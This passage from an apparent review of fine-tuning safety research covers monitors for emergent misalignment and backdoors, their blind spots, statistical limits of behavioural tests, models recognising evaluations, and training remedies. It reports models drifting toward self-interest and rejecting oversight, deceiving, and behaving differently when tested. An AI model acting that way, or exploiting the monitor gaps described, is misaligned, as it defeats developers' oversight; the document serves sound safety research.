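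The new datasets also resembled the calibration data, because bad financial advice is similar to bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues tested the effect of this similarity by replacing all the advice datasets in calibration with the dangerous sports data and number sequences. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they removed the sports data too, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Hardly any of the remaining calibration runs had made those three models misaligned, so the predictor had almost no examples of misalignment, which means that anyone using this method has to misalign a copy of the model first.

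Changes in the training method cause further trouble:

- With full fine-tuning, a monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, though it raised no false alarms. Drift levelled off within 10 steps instead of about 60. A lower alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the test results.
- With larger models, results were mixed. Monitors from the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in the 14-billion-weight Phi-4, but the random forest missed all 55 in Qwen2.5-14B. Calibrating on Qwen2.5-14B itself reduced this to 16.4%.
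- Long harmless runs can look dangerous. Over 626 steps on Alpaca, distance along the main axis alone would have flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step number and a long harmless calibration run brought false alarms down to 2.8% or less in every model and missed nothing in equally long runs on financial advice.
- If a model is already misaligned when training starts, the monitor never raises an alarm. It measures change from the starting point, so it can't tell that the starting point was bad, and recalibrating it did not give a reliable alternative.

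Just rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%, mainly because the predicted rates shifted relative to the 6% threshold. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors or models trained with reinforcement learning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan ran their code on a reasoning model and found that its internal readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, while its answers hardly changed.

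### Small amounts of harmful data

The OpenAI team's toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of a dataset was bad. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) reports detecting even smaller shares of bad data. Parekh fine-tuned small models on medical advice, 1 to 20% of it harmful, and compared their activations with the original model's on 10 to 30 prompts. Parekh then used a sparse autoencoder to split each difference into features, discarded those that mostly reflected style, and added up the squares of the remaining features' values.

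In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this score separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, even when only 1% of the training data was harmful. Harmful text did not appear in the models' output until 7.5% of the data was harmful, even with a technique that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. In a run with 5% harmful data, the score crossed the alarm line at the first checkpoint. Training on a harmless legal persona did not raise the score. Unlike the trait monitor, this method works without examples of misaligned checkpoints, but it requires the original model and some clean fine-tunes for comparison.

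The results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. All the models had between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. With rank-4 LoRA, a contaminated reading scored higher than a clean one only 82 to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Detection was about as weak in the SmolLM2 model.

The gap between clean and contaminated models grew only from 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data to 3.67 with 20%. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the harmful share, and with Parekh's constants, 1% should produce a gap of only about 0.4. The score may therefore respond to something that all the contaminated runs had in common, and testing mixtures from other sources would help show whether that is harm.

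### The refusal direction

Refusal is simpler to track, because a single direction in a model's activations strongly affects whether the model refuses. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recalculated this direction at successive checkpoints as three models were trained on instructions. The direction drifted in all three, and the largest shift came early, for instance within the first pass through the data.

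The angle between the old and new refusal directions seems to be an unreliable safety check. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses the cosine of this angle to compare 20 fine-tuned models with the chat models they came from. A cosine of 1 means that the direction hasn't moved. Cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for fine-tunes of a Llama model with one billion weights, and from 0.71 to 0.98 for those of a slightly larger Qwen model. They were only weakly related to how far the models' scores on four behavioural measures had fallen. Some models behaved much worse even though their refusal direction had hardly moved.

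To refuse a harmful request, a model needs an intact refusal direction and must activate it when it reads the request. *RefusalGuard* therefore measures both the overlap between the old and new refusal subspaces and the length of each harmful request's projection onto the old one. If the overlap stays near 1 while the projections shrink, the subspace is intact but harmful requests no longer activate it strongly.

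Both measures could still look normal in a model that complies. In Guo and colleagues' damaged models, refusal words still gained strength, but compliant words scored higher. Monitoring only the refusal subspace might miss this.

### Signals in the weights

A monitor can also look at the weights directly, without choosing any test prompts. Xiao Wang and colleagues tracked how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along $V$, the dangerous direction that they also used to score training examples:

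$$p(t)=\frac{\langle \theta_t-\theta_0,\ V\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

When Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its safety collapsed only after $p$ had reached about 6. Llama-2 showed a similar delay, but Llama-3.1's safety declined more evenly when it trained on Alpaca. So in some models, the weights move well before the answers change, which gives more warning than the trait monitor usually did.

Turning this into an alarm would require a threshold. The dangerous projection rose throughout training in all six combinations of three models and two harmless datasets, so a rise alone means little. In Qwen3-8B, $p$ ended at about 8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, which did moderate damage, and at about 12 after 50,000, which did severe damage. Those values are quite close, and Xiao Wang and colleagues did not test an alarm threshold or measure false alarms.

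Fierro and Roger (2026) apply a similar idea to emergent misalignment in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They compare a fine-tune's weight update with a direction for misaligned behaviour. According to Kaplan, their evidence that this can detect emergent misalignment is preliminary.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the directions to monitor from the weight change itself, so they don't have to be chosen in advance. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, splits the difference into separate directions, and keeps the 20 strongest from each of two matrices per layer. While the model is in use, it records the normal range of activations along these directions and flags any input whose activations fall outside that range. In nine setups with planted backdoors, it flagged 93 to 100% of the inputs that contained the trigger and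 fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It also flagged 36 to 95% of questions about topics that developers had trained three models to forget.

The method detects unusual inputs to a finished model, so it doesn't identify which checkpoint went wrong. The strongest directions also correspond to what a model learned most, which may be harmless. Zhong and Raghunathan found directions in public chat models for mathematics, emoji and writing prompts for an image generator.

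*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes looking for the trigger itself by matching the directions of a weight change to words in the model's vocabulary. The test needs clean fine-tunes of the same original model for comparison, but no poisoned examples. It may not work on every backdoor, because earlier research cited in the paper found that poisoning might be undetectable by any analysis of the weights if the model has spare capacity.

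*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) compares successive versions of an image classifier to find planted triggers. Its "spectrum" is a histogram of the values inside each layer, not the strengths of the weights. The method fine-tunes the classifier on clean data many times to learn how much the histograms normally change, then flags any update that changes them unusually. Across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, it classified 95% of models correctly after one update and 89% after several, when harmless drift had built up. It needs only clean test images, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger.

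Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, does use the spectrum of the weights, to detect wrong labels. The measure is the tail index, which describes how the largest eigenvalues (the squared strengths, up to a constant) are spread out. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the largest tenth of them and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the cutoff, the standard estimate is

$$\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^{-1}$$

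A low tail index means a few directions are far stronger than the rest. A network that learns a real rule tends to concentrate it in a few strong directions, while one that memorises random labels must spread its changes over many. Loftus trained small networks to read handwritten digits with 21 levels of label noise, from none to completely random. The tail index of one middle layer explained 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy, compared with 14.9% for the best measure based on the size of the weights. A detector calibrated on artificial noise also detected human annotators' mistakes in a set of small photographs.

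But when Loftus kept the labels clean and varied settings such as the learning rate and the width of the network, the tail index explained only 16.7% of the variation. It can detect bad labels, but it is little help in finding other causes of poor performance. Loftus also trained the networks from scratch, so their weights reflected only the noisy data, whereas a fine-tuned language model's weights mostly reflect pretraining. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the largest tenth of the eigenvalues numbers about 410, and a rank-16 LoRA addition can lift at most 16 of them above the previous maximum. The tail index of the whole matrix would therefore probably change very little, even if the labels were bad. Calculating it for the weight change alone wouldn't help much either, because a rank-16 change has only 16 eigenvalues above zero.

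## What behavioural tests of a fine-tuned model catch and miss

A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service can't read the model's activations or weights, so the company can only ask the model questions before and after training and compare the answers. A model's answers to the same question vary from one run to the next, so part of any difference is due to chance.

### How large a change has to be

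Suppose a model gives 4 misaligned answers in 1,000 before fine-tuning and 9 in 1,000 afterwards. The rate has more than doubled, from 0.4% to 0.9%. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.004\times 0.996}{1000}+\frac{0.009\times 0.991}{1000}}\approx 0.0036$$

or 0.36 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.5 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.2. It could easily be chance.

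Jerry Kaplan (not the Kaplan who studied how new facts disturb old ones) calculates that a tester would need about 4,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true change of this size. This assumes the answers are independent, but answers to the same question aren't. In Kaplan's experiments, asking each question in several wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which could raise the number needed to about 12,000. Thousands of answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions give a precise rate for those questions but little information about others.

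Collecting more answers doesn't correct a judge model's mistakes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other about excrement, and 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, were judged misaligned. A rise in the misalignment rate after training on harmful data therefore needs to be compared with the result of a second fine-tune on harmless data.

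Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel when the same judge scores both models. They cancel only if they stay the same, and they may change if fine-tuning alters the form of the answers, as with the one-letter replies that Llama Guard misjudged.

### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions from Turner and colleagues' data. The share of subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ran from 0 to 100%, and the remaining answers were correct. Kaplan used the same questions and amount of training at every dose and mainly compared results with those of the 0% model, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

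The test had three parts, each scored separately. Thirty questions tested for self-interest by checking whether the model would decline resources or access its task didn't need. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions came in six wordings. The third part was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench.

To measure noise, Kaplan had every model answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of answers. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The smallest drift in self-interest that the test could reliably detect was about 3 points in Qwen with its reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Llama and in Qwen with its reasoning off. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. The judge contributed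 only 2 to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

The table gives the results for Qwen, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. The self-interest columns show the change in the share of aligned answers relative to the 0% model, in percentage points. The last column shows how far the model's activations moved along Nghiem and colleagues' power-seeking direction, as a percentage of the movement at the full dose.

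| Harmful share | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | -4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | -0.9 | -15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | -1.2 | -30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | -8.7 | -36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | -12.1 | -42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

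With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its fine-tuning data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share rose, matching the internal reading. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, losing 19 points when 75% of the data was harmful and 31 points at 100%. Qwen's acceptance of oversight with reasoning off also fell by 10 to 20 points when at least 75% of the data was harmful.

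Training on entirely correct medical advice cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, but self-interest did not get worse in either model. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but the results match what Qi and colleagues found for harmless data.

### What the reasoning does

At a dose of 75%, a little reasoning removed most of the drift from Qwen's answers. Self-interest fell by 21 points when the model didn't reason and by 5 when it reasoned for 256 tokens, although Kaplan usually cut it off before it finished. At the full dose, 256 tokens of reasoning roughly halved the drift, from 40 points to 20.

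Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence. In this experiment, at a dose of 75%, the drift was 15 points with either filler, 23 with no reasoning and 5 with real reasoning. The content of the reasoning clearly matters. It's less certain that filler has any effect, since only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

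The model didn't seem to be masking misaligned reasoning with aligned answers, since fewer than 2% of replies combined the two. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence over the answer. Fine-tuning on the same advice with reasoning included would help test the first explanation.

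A third possible explanation, that reasoning brings Qwen's score too close to perfect to show much difference, can't account for most of the effect. With reasoning off, the odds of an aligned answer at a dose of 75% were about a fifth of the odds at 0%. The same proportional drop in the odds with reasoning on would have lowered the score from about 97% to 84%, but it fell by only about one point.

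The claim that reasoning hides the drift almost entirely is still slightly too strong. When Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This happened at least once on 30% of questions for the 0% model and 40% for the 100% model. In the runs that cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and required an answer, the 75% model had drifted by a detectable 4 points. Some readings with reasoning on also came from different servers, which alone could shift a score by up to 3 points.

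The 30-point gap between the two modes is far too large for these problems to explain. But the evidence comes from one author, who tested two small models and did only one training run for most doses, so the 90% threshold may not apply elsewhere. Chua and colleagues found misaligned answers in the larger Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, but they trained it only on entirely harmful or entirely correct data. Their result agrees with Kaplan's at the full dose but doesn't show whether reasoning would hide the effects of smaller doses in a larger model.

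### Eight kinds of misconduct

In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged seven kinds of behaviour and found no detectable change after fully harmful training, although self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, published in November 2026, breaks misalignment down more finely. It uses 3,202 test items to score eight kinds of misconduct, and leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

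$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for misconduct that fine-tuning used up. Gemma-4-31B, for example, already gave deceptive answers about 70% of the time on this test, which pressures models to deny facts. A rise of 12 points used up roughly two-fifths of the room that was left.

The next table averages the shifts over eight models and the fine-tuning datasets. All but one of the harmful datasets had a control dataset with the same prompts but good answers.

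| Kind of misconduct | Harmful data | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | -0.114 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | -0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment, such as rejecting oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | -0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | -0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | -0.021 |

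Nine of the 13 datasets shifted deception more than any other kind of misconduct. After training on insecure code or wrong mathematics, the models gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the wrong mathematics shifted deception by 0.31. Datasets that taught sycophancy or hallucination shifted the average over the other kinds of misconduct by more than twice as much as wrong financial advice did, but produced fewer misaligned answers to the eight questions (17% and 8%, against 18%). The insecure-code result is the least certain of these, because its control used different prompts and one model also got considerably worse after training on the secure code.

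A single score measures the overall size of the change fairly well. Its correlation with the average shift was 0.84, and most of the variation between fine-tunes was along one dimension, on which all eight kinds of misconduct rise together. The score was much worse at tracking some kinds of misconduct. It explained 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception.

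When two fine-tunes had the same score on the eight questions but clearly different profiles, deception was the biggest difference in 63% of cases. That figure needs some caution, because deception is one of the kinds on which the two judge models agreed least with a human annotator. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the annotator was 0.44 and 0.36, from only about 22 answers. Some of the apparent variety may therefore come from the judges' mistakes about deception. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so their confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

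Averaging over questions can mislead, just as averaging over behaviours can. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data, misaligned answers to prompts with a coding cue became more common on average. But the rate fell over part of the range for the question about what the model would wish for, and repeated training runs ruled out noise as the cause.

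### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model answering test questions as it would answer a user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Newer models from the same company did better. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not consider the question unprompted.

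A model's answers seldom show whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in the activations of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones reasonably well, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained such signs. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has detected a test.

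Heidari and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning during Olmo 3's development sharpened this internal distinction. If a company's own fine-tuning does the same, the model may treat the test differently after fine-tuning than before, and comparing the two results would mix that change with the drift the test is meant to measure.

Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

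- In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a test-versus-real-use direction changed its behaviour on three tasks, and random directions did not.
- Earlier studies summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that such steering can make behaviour safer or less safe, depending on the model.
- In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and in one of them a model suspected a test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

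Heidari and colleagues recount that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Kaplan checked for the problem and found no sign of it, but the check was weak. Answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others, but nearly all the questions looked like tests, so there was little contrast to measure. Two judges gave them an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Kaplan also points out that Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, when its prompt contained 100 harmful medical exchanges, and that its answers did not drift in that condition. The same result would be expected if Qwen had behaved well because it recognised the test.

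### Combining answers with internal readings

Internal readings can reveal a change that reasoning keeps out of the answers, as they did in Qwen at a dose of 75%, but they are poor evidence that the change is harmful. When Kaplan trained Qwen on only correct advice, its power-seeking reading shifted a long way although its answers on self-interest got no worse. Fully harmful data moved the reading only about one and a half times as far. On some traits, two training runs on the same data could also differ by about 20% of the full movement. Testers therefore need the answers to tell harmful drift from harmless, and those who can't see inside a model can recover much of the missing information by switching its reasoning off.

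Both methods depend on the choice of prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model looked aligned in chat after further safety training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers after training on only 5% insecure code, but only when the prompt asked for a Python string. A tester who knows the training data can include its subject or format in the test questions. Internal readings also depend on the prompts. Kaplan took them on Nghiem and colleagues' 115 neutral prompts, which would probably not bring out behaviour that needs a cue from the training data.

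## Training choices that change how much is lost

The same dataset can erode a model's values and capabilities severely or hardly at all, depending on how developers train on it. This matters most after a monitor or test has detected a possible loss, because a developer may want to keep the data and change the training method instead.

### The same tasks under SFT and reinforcement learning

In the broadest comparison, Elcock and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics and programming tasks changed models' behavior about three times as much as RLVR on the same tasks. They tested two Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and measured 15 aspects of behavior, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery and power-seeking.

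SFT's average change of about 5 percentage points hides a wide range, from a fall of 26.0 to a rise of 18.4. The largest changes were in safety, factuality and controllability, which includes accepting correction and not seeking power. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 had clearly shifted after SFT and only three after RLVR. All three were in the largest Llama model, which resisted more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more facts. (The nearly even split between improvements and losses after SFT may be slightly off, because the paper's list of metrics treats a lower rate of accepting modification as better, the reverse of its own definition of corrigibility.)

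Some of the difference in forgetting between SFT and RLVR may come from the training settings. SFT used two to four times the learning rate of RLVR and about twice as many steps, and each was run with only one random seed. But Shenfeld and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning after trying dozens of settings, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

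Elcock and colleagues also tried SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities:

$$L(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new},\text{original})$$

In two models with 3 billion weights, raising the penalty strength $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average drift from 4.68 to 2.29 points and the number of clearly shifted scores from 32 to 13 out of 112. The penalty pulls a model back toward its starting point whether the change was good or bad, so it also removed some improvements.

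Changes inside the models matched changes in behaviour fairly well. For seven traits, the researchers measured the distance between the model's average activations on examples with and without the trait. SFT shrank this distance for refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly preserved it. The correlation between this distance and behavioural drift ranged in absolute value from 0.57 for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Several data points were checkpoints from the same run, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be.

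### When stopping early helps

Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping can fully prevent drift, because much of it had appeared by the time the models learned the task. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint they tested and 11.8 points by the end. Sycophancy increased early and then partly subsided, but the model's activations kept moving away from the original throughout training.

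Schreiber and Goldstein were much more optimistic than Elcock and colleagues about early stopping, based on models trained on insecure code. Their secure-code controls cancelled out the general effects of training on code. Elcock and colleagues trained on correct solutions and compared the result with the original model, so they measured the kind of side effect that those controls cancel out. Early stopping can therefore stop a model from generalizing a harmful lesson and still leave most of SFT's ordinary side effects in place. It also works only if the harm appears late in training, which it didn't in Schreiber and Goldstein's models trained on bad medical advice.

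### Gentler settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that earlier studies blamed on harmless data. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with ordinary settings, it gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful requests. They reduced this to 4.6% by lowering the learning rate, using larger batches and accumulating gradients over more batches before each update. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%.

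They also tested a method that keeps a running average of the weights during training. The next table compares the three approaches after training on Dolly. The last column shows scores on harmless prompts from a jailbreak test, so a low score suggests excessive caution.

| Model and training | Harmful requests: unsafe answers | Jailbreak prompts: unsafe answers | Harmless prompts: score |
|---|---|---|---|
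| Llama-2 7B, ordinary | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tuned settings | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, weight averaging | 3.1% | 70.6% | 87.6% |
| Phi-3 3B, ordinary | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Phi-3 3B, tuned settings | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
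| Phi-3 3B, weight averaging | 1.5% | 49.4% | 78.6% |

Better settings clearly helped, but Qwen and Phi still gave many more unsafe answers than Llama, and all three models did worse on harmless prompts. The data also mattered, since fine-tuning on a third instruction dataset, ORCA, left Llama-2 with almost no unsafe answers.

The main weakness of the study by Kim and colleagues is that it used a general chat test to check whether the models had still learned something. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already chat before fine-tuning, so a run that barely changed the model would look both safe and capable. A company that needs a model to learn something new should measure that learning directly.

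The results of weight averaging are also hard to explain from the published formula. At each step, the new average is a fraction $\eta$ of the old average plus $1-\eta$ of the current weights. With the best reported value, $\eta=0.25$, the original model's share shrinks to about a millionth after ten steps, so the average should soon be almost identical to the current weights. The results may be sound, but the code probably does not follow the formula.

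Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much safety and capability a model can keep at the same time. These limits are compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because a badly tuned run can fall far short of them.

LoRA also reduced the safety loss. With it, 3.7% of Llama-2's answers were unsafe. Guo and colleagues found a similar benefit. LoRA protects general ability less reliably. In one experiment, a small language model trained with LoRA learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old than it did with full fine-tuning.

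### A learning rate that follows the loss

A low learning rate has an obvious cost, because the model learns more slowly. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that is cautious only when the loss is high. They prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, one training step increases the loss on old tasks by at most

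$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L}+C_2\,\eta^2L$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A high loss allows a large gradient, and a large gradient can move old predictions a long way. FINCH therefore sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, using a smoothed loss and a cap. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold.

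Other methods give difficult tokens less weight, but these may be the tokens the model has to learn, such as an unfamiliar name. FINCH keeps the training objective unchanged. Prashant and colleagues tested it on Galician instructions, chemistry questions and facts about invented authors. The table shows the results for the invented authors, with forgetting averaged over four general tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
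|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | -9.6 points | 83.3% | -9.0 points |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8% | -1.5 | 69.5% | -1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | -7.4 | 82.0% | -5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | -1.2 |

Across both models and all three tasks, the average losses added up to 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. In these totals, gains on some tests offset losses on others. On the invented authors, FINCH also reduced Qwen's loss of truthfulness from 13.9 points to 2.6. It was less successful at keeping the model's stated confidence accurate, with the error score for confidence rising by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after SFT.

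The experiments are more convincing than the theory. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradient so that its size has much less effect on the step. The proof's upper bound on forgetting may also be far above the actual amount. FINCH might work just because it starts training slowly and speeds up later. Prashant and colleagues didn't test refusals, so the 93% figure doesn't cover them.

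### Replaying old text

Replay mixes earlier training data into fine-tuning to help the model retain what it learned from that data. Developers who fine-tune a released model seldom have its pretraining data, but in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the model can generate a substitute. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it produced passages that resembled medical papers, essays and Python code.

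They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on the self-generated text almost completely prevented the drop, and so did the same penalty on pretraining data from a different model, Olmo 3. Training the model to predict the Olmo 3 text instead made it forget more than it did with no replay. Learning to predict another model's data is a new task, whereas the KL penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions.

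Marek and colleagues applied this penalty to text outside the fine-tuning data, so the model was free to give new answers about Verilog as long as its predictions elsewhere stayed the same. Elcock and colleagues applied theirs to the fine-tuning data itself, where the model is supposed to change.

Replay works only if the model has spare capacity for the new material. Marek and colleagues pretrained two English models with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then taught both Spanish. With replay, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, so those models may be the hardest to fine-tune without loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that limited capacity didn't explain forgetting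 in their experiments, but the two results are compatible because their models may have had capacity to spare.

In most of these experiments, each training step used one batch of new data and one of old, which roughly doubles the computation per step. But replaying old data also allows a higher learning rate. Without replay, the researchers had to lower the rate to limit forgetting, and when the rate was already low, halving it doubled the number of steps needed.

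Marek and colleagues tested knowledge but not refusals. Text that resembles web pages and code contains few refused requests, so there is little reason to expect that replaying it would protect refusals.

### Adding safety examples

The direct way to protect refusals is to include some in the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-3.5. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them made the models much less harmful, with no clear drop in general ability.

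Training with 2,000 safety examples also made the model overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. Safety examples phrased as harmful questions ("How do I...") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than examples phrased as instructions did.

Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models, so their safety data taught refusal for the first time. Kim and colleagues added the same data while fine-tuning an already aligned Llama-2. This reduced unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.8% when fine-tuning on Dolly and from 18.5% to 9.8% on Alpaca, about as much as tuning the training settings did. A stricter method, A-GEM, adjusts any update that conflicts with the safety examples. It reduced unsafe answers on Dolly to 0.6%, but the score on harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 67.6%.

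### Asking for the bad behaviour

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for data that teaches something unwanted. Developers put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. For emergent misalignment, they used the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced misalignment after training on insecure code, on cheating at harmless tasks and on unpopular tastes in art and music, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

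The likely explanation is that an instruction to be evil makes insecure code more probable, and training pushes less hard toward responses that are already probable. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

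The method can also weaken a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. Telling the model that it is evil only when the prompt contains an unusual token was effective, while simply telling it to be evil was much less so. The developer still has to suspect that a backdoor exists and guess roughly what it does.

Inoculation hides the behaviour more than it removes it. Other system prompts could still bring out misalignment in the inoculated models, including one about writing secure code ("insecure" code in the paper's introduction). The security-class requests in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment probably act as an inoculation too, with the same weakness.

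### Five defences compared

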